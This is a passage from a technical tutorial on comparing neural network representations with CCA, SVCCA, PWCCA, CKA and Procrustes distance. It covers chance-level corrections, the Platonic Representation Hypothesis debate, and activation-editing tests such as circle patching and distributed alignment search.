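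The best-known experiment concerns the order in which layers learn. Raghu and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was a ResNet and the other was a plain convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. At several points in training, they compared each layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers generally reached their final form in order, starting from the input, except for the very top layers.

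The method itself may produce some of this pattern. If a first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, each patch contains 27 numbers. For almost any choice of filters, the 64 outputs before the non-linearity span every linear function of those 27 numbers. Plain CCA would therefore make that layer look fully converged before training started. A second experiment gives better evidence. Raghu and colleagues froze the layers one after another from the bottom up, so that each stopped learning at a set point in training. This saved computation, and accuracy on new images appeared to improve. Freezing the lower layers should have reduced accuracy if they had still needed to change.

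They also tested how many directions a network needs. They compared two runs of a convolutional network and projected the activations of a 512-neuron layer onto the directions SVCCA ranked highest. With only 25 directions and no retraining, accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512. Matching that accuracy took far more neurons when they were chosen at random or by largest activation. Even 100 well-chosen neurons could not match the accuracy of the top 20 directions, so each of those directions must be spread over several neurons.

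If only k directions in a layer matter, the layer can be made smaller. Let P be the k × n matrix that projects the layer's activations h onto those directions, and let W be the next layer's weight matrix. The next layer can then compute (WPᵀ)(Ph) instead of Wh. Between two layers of 512 neurons, setting k = 25 reduces the number of weights from 262,144 to 25,600. In one case, Raghu and colleagues shrank several top layers in succession to 0.35 of their original size with hardly any effect on performance.

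Because these experiments intervene on the network, they support the claim that the remaining directions were not needed for accuracy on CIFAR-10. They are weaker evidence for the value of comparing two networks, because the baselines were single neurons, and the top 25 principal components of one network might have done equally well.

The paper uses the Fourier transform to reduce the computation needed for convolutional layers. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 activations per image, so its covariance matrix has over four billion entries. If the data contain every shifted copy of each image, with wrap-around at the edges, the covariance within each channel is circulant in both directions. The Fourier transform then splits the full matrix into 1,024 blocks of 64 × 64, with about four million entries in total, and CCA can process the blocks one at a time.

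### PWCCA

Morcos and colleagues found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final version were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. Directions that settled early stayed stable, while the others kept drifting. The researchers concluded that the drifting directions were mostly noise, and that weighting all directions equally in the mean underestimates how similar two networks are.

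Their solution, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps every direction but weights it by how much of the layer it accounts for. Let h_i be the i-th canonical variable of X, scaled to length 1, and x_j the column of activations for neuron j. Then

α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|

PWCCA = Σ_i α_i ρ_i / Σ_i α_i

where ⟨h_i, x_j⟩ is the dot product. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two layers can change the score.

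Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations in PWCCA gives the R² of a linear regression, which is the share of X's variance that Y predicts. The table shows the difference by comparing the toy layer with two other three-dimensional layers, one sharing only its odd–even coordinate and the other only its circle. The canonical variables are taken along the toy layer's own axes.

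| Shared part | Mean correlation | PWCCA | Regression R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd–even coordinate | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Circle | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

PWCCA falls between a score that ignores variance and one that follows it, but unlike either, it can change when the neurons of X are rotated. Its weights are sums of absolute values, which depend on the choice of axes. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so part of a PWCCA score computed there is too.

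Morcos and colleagues used the method to test whether networks that generalise are more similar to one another than networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and five with a single shared set of random labels. Both groups reached almost zero training loss. All the networks were about equally similar in the early layers, but in the later layers the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on correct labels, which suggests that there are many ways to memorise the same random labels.

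Another experiment varied width, from a quarter of the standard number of filters to seven times as many. Wider networks ended up more similar to each other and more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance (1 minus the score) was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggest that similarity between runs could predict accuracy without any test data. The correlation is limited evidence for this, because the networks differed mainly in width, which could raise similarity and accuracy separately. Umar and Laio found cases in which networks that generalised better were not better aligned, though they used their own neighbour-based measure.

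### Use on language models

Morcos and colleagues also applied PWCCA to LSTM language models and again found that lower layers settled first. The pattern looked different in a deeper LSTM when they used the unweighted mean, so the choice of score affects the conclusion.

Google's code for both methods, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), has been read-only since January 2023, but researchers still use SVCCA in new ways. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018) compares an LSTM language model with small networks trained to predict a tag for the next word, such as its grammatical category or topic. A rising SVCCA score suggests that the language model's activations increasingly vary in the same way as the tagger's. This is somewhat like a probe, except that the target is all the tagger's activations instead of the tag.

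*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares features from SAEs trained on different language models. It first pairs features that activate strongly on the same tokens, then applies SVCCA and other scores to the matched sets. The feature pairs play the role that inputs play in ordinary CCA. The paper reports similar feature spaces across a range of models, but does not claim that the SAEs have found the models' true features. SVCCA requires a pairing, so the result depends on the pairing being right, and randomly paired features are the natural baseline.

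In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare attention heads within one model. They record each head's query vectors, which help determine where it attends, and average them over the tokens of each answer. This gives one matrix per head, with one row per question. To compare two heads, they sum atanh(ρ) over the canonical correlations ρ instead of averaging the correlations, so a correlation of 0.99 contributes almost five times as much as one of 0.5. They then link the most similar heads into a graph. Models that reasoned better had graphs with tighter clusters and short paths between the clusters.

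Huang and colleagues pruned models (removed some of their weights) while sparing heads connected mainly within their own cluster. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was up to 20% lower than with competing methods, which is some evidence that the graph contains useful information about the heads. However, similarity measured as a sum grows with the number of directions SVCCA retains, so heads that vary in many directions may look similar to every other head.

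### How chance produces high correlations

CCA chooses its combinations to fit the data, so with too few inputs it finds strong correlations between layers that have nothing in common. In the example with networks A and B, at least one of the two correlations had to be 1, because four centred inputs leave only three dimensions, and two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line.

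The size of the effect is easy to calculate for independent random layers. After centring, each neuron is a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. A whitened column of X points in a random direction in that space, and on average a fraction q/(n − 1) of its squared length lies in the q-dimensional subspace spanned by Y. Therefore

expected mean squared correlation = q/(n − 1)

For two layers of width 500 on 1,001 inputs, this is 500/1,000 = 0.5. The individual correlations spread widely around the average. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review, describes the Wachter distribution, which is their limiting distribution for wide layers. When both layers have width p and a = p/(n − 1) is at most ½, the largest squared correlation is close to 4a(1 − a).

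| Inputs | Expected mean squared correlation | Largest correlation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,001 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2,501 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 5,001 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 10,001 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 50,001 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

With 751 inputs, two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 750-dimensional space must share at least 250 dimensions, so at least 250 of the correlations are exactly 1. Once each layer's width reaches n − 1, where n is the number of inputs, both layers span the whole space and every correlation is 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unaffected by invertible maps has the same problem when layers are at least as wide as the number of inputs, so summarizing the correlations differently can't help.

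The number embeddings of the clock network fall into this range. They have 113 rows and 128 columns, so two such embeddings would normally have perfect canonical correlations even if one were random. This holds even if most of the variance lies in a few waves, because whitening scales up any slight noise in the other directions until it has the same variance as the waves.

Brain recordings capture only a small sample of the neurons. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) analyse this problem for CCA and other scores in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. For a fixed set of inputs, leaving out neurons removes combinations of neurons that CCA could have used, so each canonical correlation can only fall or stay the same.

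### Four remedies and their costs

notebook.community's *Introduction*, a copy of the tutorial for the SVCCA code, recommends using five to ten times as many inputs as neurons. By the formula above, that still gives unrelated layers a mean squared correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. Reducing it to 0.01 for a layer of width 4,096 takes about 410,000 inputs. Tokens from the same passage also resemble one another, so a large sample of text may contain fewer independent inputs than it appears to. And sometimes there are no more inputs to collect, as with the 113 numbers of the clock network.

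The score needs a baseline, whatever the sample. The tutorial uses 10,000 images to compare layers of width 500 from two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and repeats each calculation on random numbers as the baseline.

| Score | Trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the top 20 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
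| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

PWCCA raises the score for the trained networks but leaves the chance level unchanged. Truncation lowers the chance level by reducing the width from 500 to 20. Another possible baseline is the score after shuffling the rows of one matrix, which breaks the link between the layers but keeps the real activations.

Truncation requires someone to choose how many directions to keep, and the discarded ones may matter. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network accounted for only about 5% of the variance, but the network relied on it. Bartlett's test, a classical significance test, can estimate how many correlations are real. Morcos and colleagues describe it but chose not to use it, because it has to be repeated for each candidate number of correlations and takes a lot of computation.

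A researcher can also fit the weights w and v on half of the inputs and measure the correlations on the other half. For independent layers, the correlations on the second half average about zero, however high they were on the first. But halving the data makes the fitted weights less accurate, so the method tends to underestimate real similarity. The half used for fitting also needs to contain more inputs than there are neurons. Otherwise many different weights fit perfectly, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

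Regularised CCA whitens X with (C_X + κI)^(−1/2) instead of C_X^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and κ is a positive constant, and it treats Y in the same way. A direction with variance λ then has variance λ/(λ + κ) after whitening, instead of 1. With κ = 0.5, the toy layer's odd–even coordinate has a variance of 0.95 after whitening and each circle coordinate has 0.5, while a direction of faint noise has almost none. The numbers CCA returns are then no longer correlations and shrink as κ grows, so they need rescaling before comparison.

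Kornblith and colleagues consider having to choose κ a serious drawback for exploratory work. Cross-validation, which tests many values on held-out data, is slow, and the best value depends on the sample size. The meaning of "similar" also changes with κ. When κ is zero, every direction counts equally, as in ordinary CCA. As κ grows, high-variance directions count for more, and the measure, suitably rescaled, approaches linear CKA.

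## What similarity scores between networks do and do not show

The main alternative to CCA is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019 as a way to compare neural networks. CCA finds matching combinations of neurons in two layers, while CKA tests whether pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other.

### How CKA works

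For a centred activation matrix X, the n × n table G_X = XXᵀ holds the dot product between the activations of every pair of inputs. Linear CKA treats the tables of two layers as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA(X, Y) = Σ_ij G_X(i, j) G_Y(i, j) / (‖G_X‖ ‖G_Y‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, such as one that fades quickly with distance, but Kornblith and colleagues found that this rarely changed the results.

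Rotating a layer or multiplying all its activations by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single direction changes it. Applying any invertible linear map to a layer does not change CCA. In the earlier example of networks A and B, B's two neurons were the sum and difference of A's. That map combines a rotation and reflection with an overall scaling, so CKA and CCA both give a score of 1. Multiplying B's second neuron by 10 leaves CCA at 1 but lowers CKA to 0.20.

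The two scores are closely related. Let u_i and λ_i be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G_X, and v_j and μ_j those of G_Y. Then

mean squared CCA correlation = Σ_i Σ_j ⟨u_i, v_j⟩² / p

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j ⟨u_i, v_j⟩² / √(Σ_i λ_i² · Σ_j μ_j²)

where p is the width of the narrower layer. Both add up the squared overlaps between the principal components of the two layers, but CKA weights each overlap by the variance of the components on both sides.

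To argue for CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was at the same depth. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA correlation | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% |
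| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The mean CCA correlation did much worse than guessing, so it must have consistently picked particular wrong layers. One possible reason is that its chance level rises with layer width, which makes wide layers score as similar to every other layer. The transformer results fit this explanation, because all the layers compared there had the same width, every score beat guessing, and the mean squared CCA correlation was among the best. The test therefore shows a large advantage for CKA in one kind of network, but not in general.

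### One pair of layers, three scores

Let a, b and c be independent quantities with variance 1 across inputs. Suppose one network has a layer X = (10a, b) and another has a layer Y = (10c, b).

CCA matches b with b, which gives a correlation of 1, and a with c, which gives a correlation of 0, so the mean correlation is 0.5.

SVCCA first drops directions with little variance. In X, the coordinate 10a has 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so a 99% threshold removes b, and the same happens in Y. Only a and c remain, and the score is 0. (With the cut-off based on singular values, SVCCA would keep b and give 0.5.)

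For linear CKA, the only nonzero covariance between the layers is between the two copies of b. It equals 1, so the numerator is 1. Each layer's own covariance matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so the denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001. The score is about 0.0001.

Now suppose the output depends only on b, so that both networks answer "yes" when b is positive. They give the same answer to every input, but only CCA detects what they share.

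A similarity score that gives more weight to high-variance directions can be high even when two networks give unrelated answers. Suppose their layers are (10a, b) and (10a, c), where a, b and c are independent and have equal variance. The score is high because both layers contain 10a, but the first network answers only from b and the second only from c.

| | Same answers, (10a, b) and (10c, b) | Unrelated answers, (10a, b) and (10a, c) |
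|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA at 99% of variance | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

CCA also gets the second case wrong. It gives 0.5 both times because it counts the directions the layers share, regardless of which directions the output depends on. The factor of 10 is extreme, but the situation is realistic. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a feature that accounted for about 5% of the variance determined one of the network's two answers.

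### Scores against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared similarity scores with what networks can do. They reasoned that a good score should respond to changes that affect behaviour and ignore changes that don't. Besides CKA and PWCCA, they tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain. If both layers are centred and scaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the distance is

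2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values.

The first test compared copies of BERT, an early transformer for text, trained from different random seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of its own network, so changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the depth. CKA did better, with the other copy's layer 7 scoring as closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same network. By the Procrustes distance, the other copy's layer 7 was closer only than layers of the same network that were at least four or five layers away.

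In their second test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once its distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between networks trained from different random seeds. They also trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

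| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

We can work out why CKA is so slow to react. If we keep only a layer's top k components, the CKA between the original and the reduced layer is

√(Σ_{i≤k} λ_i² / Σ_i λ_i²)

Linear CKA squares the variances of the principal components before adding them, so the largest ones dominate. In a random walk, the first component has 61% of the variance. Keeping only that component still gives a CKA of 0.96 with the original data. The Procrustes similarity, ‖XᵀY‖_* with X and Y scaled to unit Frobenius norm, is the square root of the share of variance kept, or 0.78.

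These two tests rest on intuitions about which changes should matter, so Ding and colleagues built a larger set of comparisons. They took a collection of layers and chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. They then measured how far every other layer was from the reference under each similarity score, and how much its accuracy differed. A score does well if the layers farther from the reference also differ more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations between distance and accuracy difference for text models.

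| What varies | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and depth | Probe: film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Whole model, on sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
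| Both seeds | Whole model, on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | Whole model, on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The first three rows are the best available evidence on which scores track decodable information, meaning information a linear probe can read. All three scores track it, but CKA does best when depth varies and PWCCA does best when small components are missing. Procrustes is always close to the best. The results for depth somewhat overstate how well the scores track this information, because depth changes many properties at once. A score could order the layers correctly without responding to the information the probe reads.

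The fourth row partly weakens the case against PWCCA. McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned 100 copies of one model, changing only the random seed, and the copies ranged from 0% to nearly 60% accuracy on sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. Distances computed on ordinary sentences still tracked these differences, and PWCCA tracked them best. Some of its sensitivity to the seed therefore reflects real differences in behaviour. The correlations in the last two rows are much weaker, and on images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, no score that Ding and colleagues could compute had a rank correlation above 0.06.

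### Changing the score without changing the network

A more direct test is to alter activations while keeping the network's behaviour the same. Davari et al. (2023) did this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* and found that they could often change CKA greatly without substantially changing the network's function. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) says that one weakness Davari et al. identified is that CKA reacts strongly when a subset of the inputs moves by the same amount.

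A single input can make the CKA between two layers low even when both lead to the same outputs. Suppose a layer has 100 independent directions, each with variance 1 across 10,000 inputs. Adding a direction that the next layer ignores does not change the output for any input. But if that direction is 1,000 on one input and 0 on the rest, its variance is 100, and the CKA between the old layer and the new one is about 0.10.

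An outlier can make unrelated layers look alike. For example, two independent layers with a CKA of about 0.01 can reach 0.99 if the same input is an outlier in both. The very large first-token activations in many language models could have this effect, so researchers should check whether a high CKA between two models stays high when they leave that token out.

Noise and redundancy also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two layers with identical content, one of which also contains strong noise in many dimensions. If the content has k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA is at most about √(k/P), which is 0.1 for k = 10 and P = 1,000. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can push CKA to zero. For example, if a layer has 100 independent neurons with equal variance, adding many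 copies of one of them lowers CKA with the original layer towards 1/√100 = 0.1, although a linear probe can read the same things from both.

The same paper proves that a high linear CKA implies high similarity under the Procrustes measure and a regularised form of linear regression. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, provided outliers didn't cause it. It still gives little information about directions with small variance, as the layers (10a, b) and (10a, c) show.

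### Same function, different activations

The clock networks suggest that training can produce cases like these. Some pairs of the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained have no key frequency in common. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so if the embeddings of such a pair contained only their key frequencies, their CKA would be 0, even though both networks solve the same task and appear to use the same procedure. Conversely, a Clock network and a Pizza network can have the same circles in their embeddings but use different algorithms.

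Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far activations and function can vary independently in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers and no non-linearity, so its output is W₂W₁x and its hidden activations are h = W₁x. The output weights can undo any invertible map of these activations, as in the argument for CCA's invariance.

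CCA ignores such maps, but it is sensitive to another way that hidden activations can vary without changing the outputs. The hidden layer can also carry input directions that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel their effect. Braun and colleagues trained such a network to place items in a hierarchy, and found weights for which the items' hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant while the outputs remained correct. With those weights, the similarities between the items' hidden activations did not reflect the hierarchy.

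The freedom disappears when the weights have to be small. Braun and colleagues prove that, among the solutions with the lowest error, those that minimise ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² all have the same hidden activations on the training inputs, except for rotations and reflections. The training data therefore determine the dot product between the hidden activations for every pair of training inputs, and any two such networks have a CKA of 1.

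They found that the need for robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards these solutions, while the need for robustness to noise in the inputs or good performance on new data does not. Simulations of non-linear networks gave similar results. They therefore argue that separately trained networks often look alike because certain activations have computational advantages beyond producing the right output. Weight decay, which penalises the same sum of squared weights, may have a similar effect. A high similarity score is therefore partly evidence about how the networks were trained, and networks with a low score can still behave identically.

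Umar and Laio reach a related conclusion about networks trained on different data. They also study a two-layer linear network, which learns from noisy examples produced by a fixed linear rule. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR the ratio of signal to noise. For two networks trained on separate samples, the correlation between the input weights they learn is

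ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α > 1

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α < 1

The correlation drops to zero at α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every example, including its noise. The correlation can also rise while performance gets worse. With an SNR of 10, increasing α from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the correlation from 0.42 to 0.45. By the standard formula for this kind of regression, the error on new inputs also rises, from 0.6 to 1.0 times the signal variance.

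Conversely, identical activations do not imply identical function. Two networks can have identical hidden activations but different output weights, and a score computed only from those activations cannot distinguish them. Sweeney (2026) proves a version of this in *The Geometry of Updates* for transfer learning, in which researchers train an existing model further on a new task. Researchers sometimes use CKA or SVCCA to predict which earlier task will help most with the new one.

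The theorem concerns the head, the final matrix that turns activations into scores for each label. For one example with activations a and output error e, training changes the head in proportion to the products of their entries. The overlap between the changes from two examples is therefore

(a · a′)(e · e′)

Similarity scores measure only the first factor. Suppose two tasks have the same inputs and activations, but one uses the labels "cat" and "dog" and the other uses "car" and "truck". If each task's errors involve only its own labels, then e · e′ = 0, and training on the two tasks changes entirely separate parts of the head. Yet any score computed from activations alone will be as high between the two tasks as between either task and itself.

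The proof assumes that both tasks share a head and that their sets of labels do not overlap. It concerns how the head's weights would change, not what the network computes. In one experiment with a language model, the prompts stayed the same and only the words standing for the labels changed. Choosing the best source task from activations alone succeeded 20% of the time, the same as guessing, while a method that also used the errors succeeded 66.7% of the time. Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is useless for transfer, and activations alone were competitive when the tasks came from naturally different subject areas.

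### How much similarity to expect by chance

CKA copes better than CCA with small samples, but it too gives unrelated layers a positive score. If both layers have their variance spread evenly over d directions, the expected value is approximately

d / (n + d)

For layers of width 500 with evenly spread variance, the chance level of CKA on 1,001 inputs is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the mean squared CCA correlation. When the variance is uneven, the chance level is calculated from the participation ratio instead of the width d. A layer of width 4,096 on 1,000 inputs has a chance level of 0.80 if its variance is evenly spread, but only 0.02 if its participation ratio is 20. Corrected versions of CKA average zero for unrelated layers and can be negative. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA stabilised with 10,000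 images, while one that emphasised close neighbours needed 30,000.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they grow, even when one processes images and the other text, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their evidence was that similarity scores rose with the models' size and ability.

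Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that model size alone raises similarity scores in two ways. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, one from each model. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would typically be 2.6 standard deviations above the average for 144 pairs and 3.5 for 2,304. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller but in the same direction.

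Their correction works with any score:

1. Compute the score as usual. If the result is the maximum over all pairs of layers, record that maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order in every layer, so that the rows no longer correspond.
3. Compute the same quantity again, including the search for the maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and find a threshold τ that few shuffled results exceed, such as the 95th percentile.
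5. Replace the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

After this correction, the rising trend largely disappeared for CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance, but it survived for scores based on nearest neighbours. The simplest of these is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest in the other. For n inputs, its chance level is k/(n − 1) whatever the width of the layers, which is 1% for k = 10 and n = 1,001. Gröger and colleagues found that models become more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. They call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

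*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA considers all pairs of inputs and uses numerical similarities, while the neighbour score considers only close pairs and ignores distances. To separate the two, the paper connects all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counts the links that both models' trees share. This measure covers the whole data set but still ignores distances. After the same correction, it also rose with the ability of the models, so agreement across the whole data set does survive when it is measured by which inputs are linked.

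They then gave less credit for a shared link when the models disagreed about its length, and the trend flattened as they made this requirement stricter. The strictest setting is hard to interpret because a 0.01% difference in length removes almost two thirds of the credit, and few pairs of models would agree that closely for any reason.

Shuffling is also a weak baseline. Beating it shows only that two models have something in common when they process the same inputs, and some of that similarity comes from the inputs. For example, two photographs of beaches share colours that almost any image network would pick up. Comparison with an untrained network is a useful additional check. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different sets of images were similar to each other in their early layers and much less similar to untrained networks, so most of that similarity came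 from training.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, doubt that image and text representations will ever fully converge, because images and text contain different information. One pair of photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.96, while their captions had only 0.44. Two captions about small birds on branches had a similarity of 0.97, while their photographs had −0.06. Large mismatches like these affect about 2% of the pairs in their data. These mismatches are evidence against complete convergence, but they are compatible with the weaker trend in shared neighbours.

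### What the scores are good for

Most of these criticisms concern what people infer about function from a similarity score. Researchers can still use the scores to answer narrower questions, especially when they can check the answer against a second measurement.

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to find redundant layers in an image network without labels. They made the network deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but greater depths reduced it. In the deepest version, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. The researchers confirmed that these layers were redundant by training a classifier on each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

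Similarity scores can also help identify where a model came from. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses CKA on features derived from a language model's attention to test whether one model is a modified copy of another. If a modification changes the table of similarities between inputs by a relative amount ε, CKA falls by at most 2ε², so a change of 10% leaves a score of at least 0.98. This bound guarantees that lightly modified copies score high, but the evidence that unrelated models score low is experimental. Someone trying to hide a copy could also exploit the weaknesses that Davari et al. found.

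Similarity scores are easier to use for sorting networks into groups than for judging how similar two networks are, because sorting depends only on relative scores. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) on three tasks, and both SVCCA and CKA grouped them by architecture. This agreement is more convincing than a high value of either score, because the two scores are invariant to different transformations of the activations.

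There is some evidence that similarity also matters for behaviour. Models that answer questions about images usually combine an existing image network with an existing language model. Gideoni and colleagues report that the combined models make fewer errors on several known weak points when the two parts were more similar before they were combined. This is a correlation across models, so better components might explain both the similarity and the lower error rate. A stronger test is model stitching, in which researchers connect the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a trained linear map and measure the combined network's performance. Stitching tests whether the second network can use the first one's activations, although the trained map may also contribute to the performance.

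## Testing whether the network uses the structure found

A circle in a network's activations may not affect its answers, and similarity scores can't show whether it does. Researchers therefore edit the activations while the network runs and check how the output changes. The same edits work for any subspace, whether it comes from the Fourier transform, PCA or a probe.

### Editing a circle

Suppose a network with the earlier toy layer, whose activations are (3(−1)ⁿ, cos(2πn/8), sin(2πn/8)), has to output n + 1 (mod 8), and a researcher believes that it reads n from the circle alone. From this belief, the researcher can predict the results of four edits for n = 2.

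| Edit | New activations | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Remove the circle | (3, 0, 0) | The same for every n |
| Keep only the circle | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Patch in the circle coordinates from n = 3 | (3, −0.71, 0.71) | 4 |
| Move the point to 270° | (3, 0, −1) | 7 |

In a real network, let the columns of R be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, let m be the average activation, and let h′ be the activation on another input. Then

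remove: h − RRᵀ(h − m)

keep only: m + RRᵀ(h − m)

patch: h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

Removing a subspace tests whether the network needs it, and keeping only the subspace tests whether it is enough. When patching or moving a point, the researcher predicts which wrong answer the network will give. Moving a point also requires a formula for where each value lies, such as the helix Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's representations of numbers.

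No input produces the patched activations in the table, because the first coordinate belongs to an even number and the other two belong to 3. If the network also uses the odd–even coordinate, the patch may fail even though the network uses the circle.

### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched language models for features that need more than one direction. They grouped similar directions learned by an SAE, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA to each set of rebuilt activations. In GPT-2, one group contained the days of the week, another the months and a third the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first mostly measured how strongly the feature was active.

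A plane can also contain two unrelated quantities, or two features that never occur together. Engels and colleagues scored each group by how poorly these two descriptions fit it. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

They then gave three models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, about as many as guessing would (7 and 12), even though its activations contain both circles. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125.

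For the two better models, they tested whether the circle at the token for the starting day or month affects the answer:

1. Reduce the activations at that token to their top five principal components.
2. Fit a linear probe that places each day or month at its position on a circle.
3. Move the point to the position of another day or month, and replace everything outside the circle's plane with its average.
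4. Measure how far the logits shift from the original answer to the new one.

In early layers, this edit had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually had a larger effect than patching in the top five principal components. That comparison is biased in the circle's favour because the PCA edit left the rest of the activation in place, including any second copy of the starting day.

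The researchers also moved the point to positions that no day occupies, at 100 angles and a range of distances from the centre. In layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

This is good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle. Engels and colleagues go further and describe the circles as the basic unit of computation in these tasks. But changing Monday to Thursday should produce the answer for Thursday however the model adds the days, so the edit doesn't show that the model adds by moving round the circle.

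### Learning a subspace from its effect

To study the addition itself, a researcher has to find where the model combines its inputs, and the relevant directions may not have much variance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses directions by their effect on the output instead. It has five steps:

1. State a hypothesis as a small program with named variables. For example, the program might take a starting month and an interval and return the month that results.
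2. Take pairs of prompts. For each pair, use the program to work out the answer to the first prompt if one variable had its value from the second.
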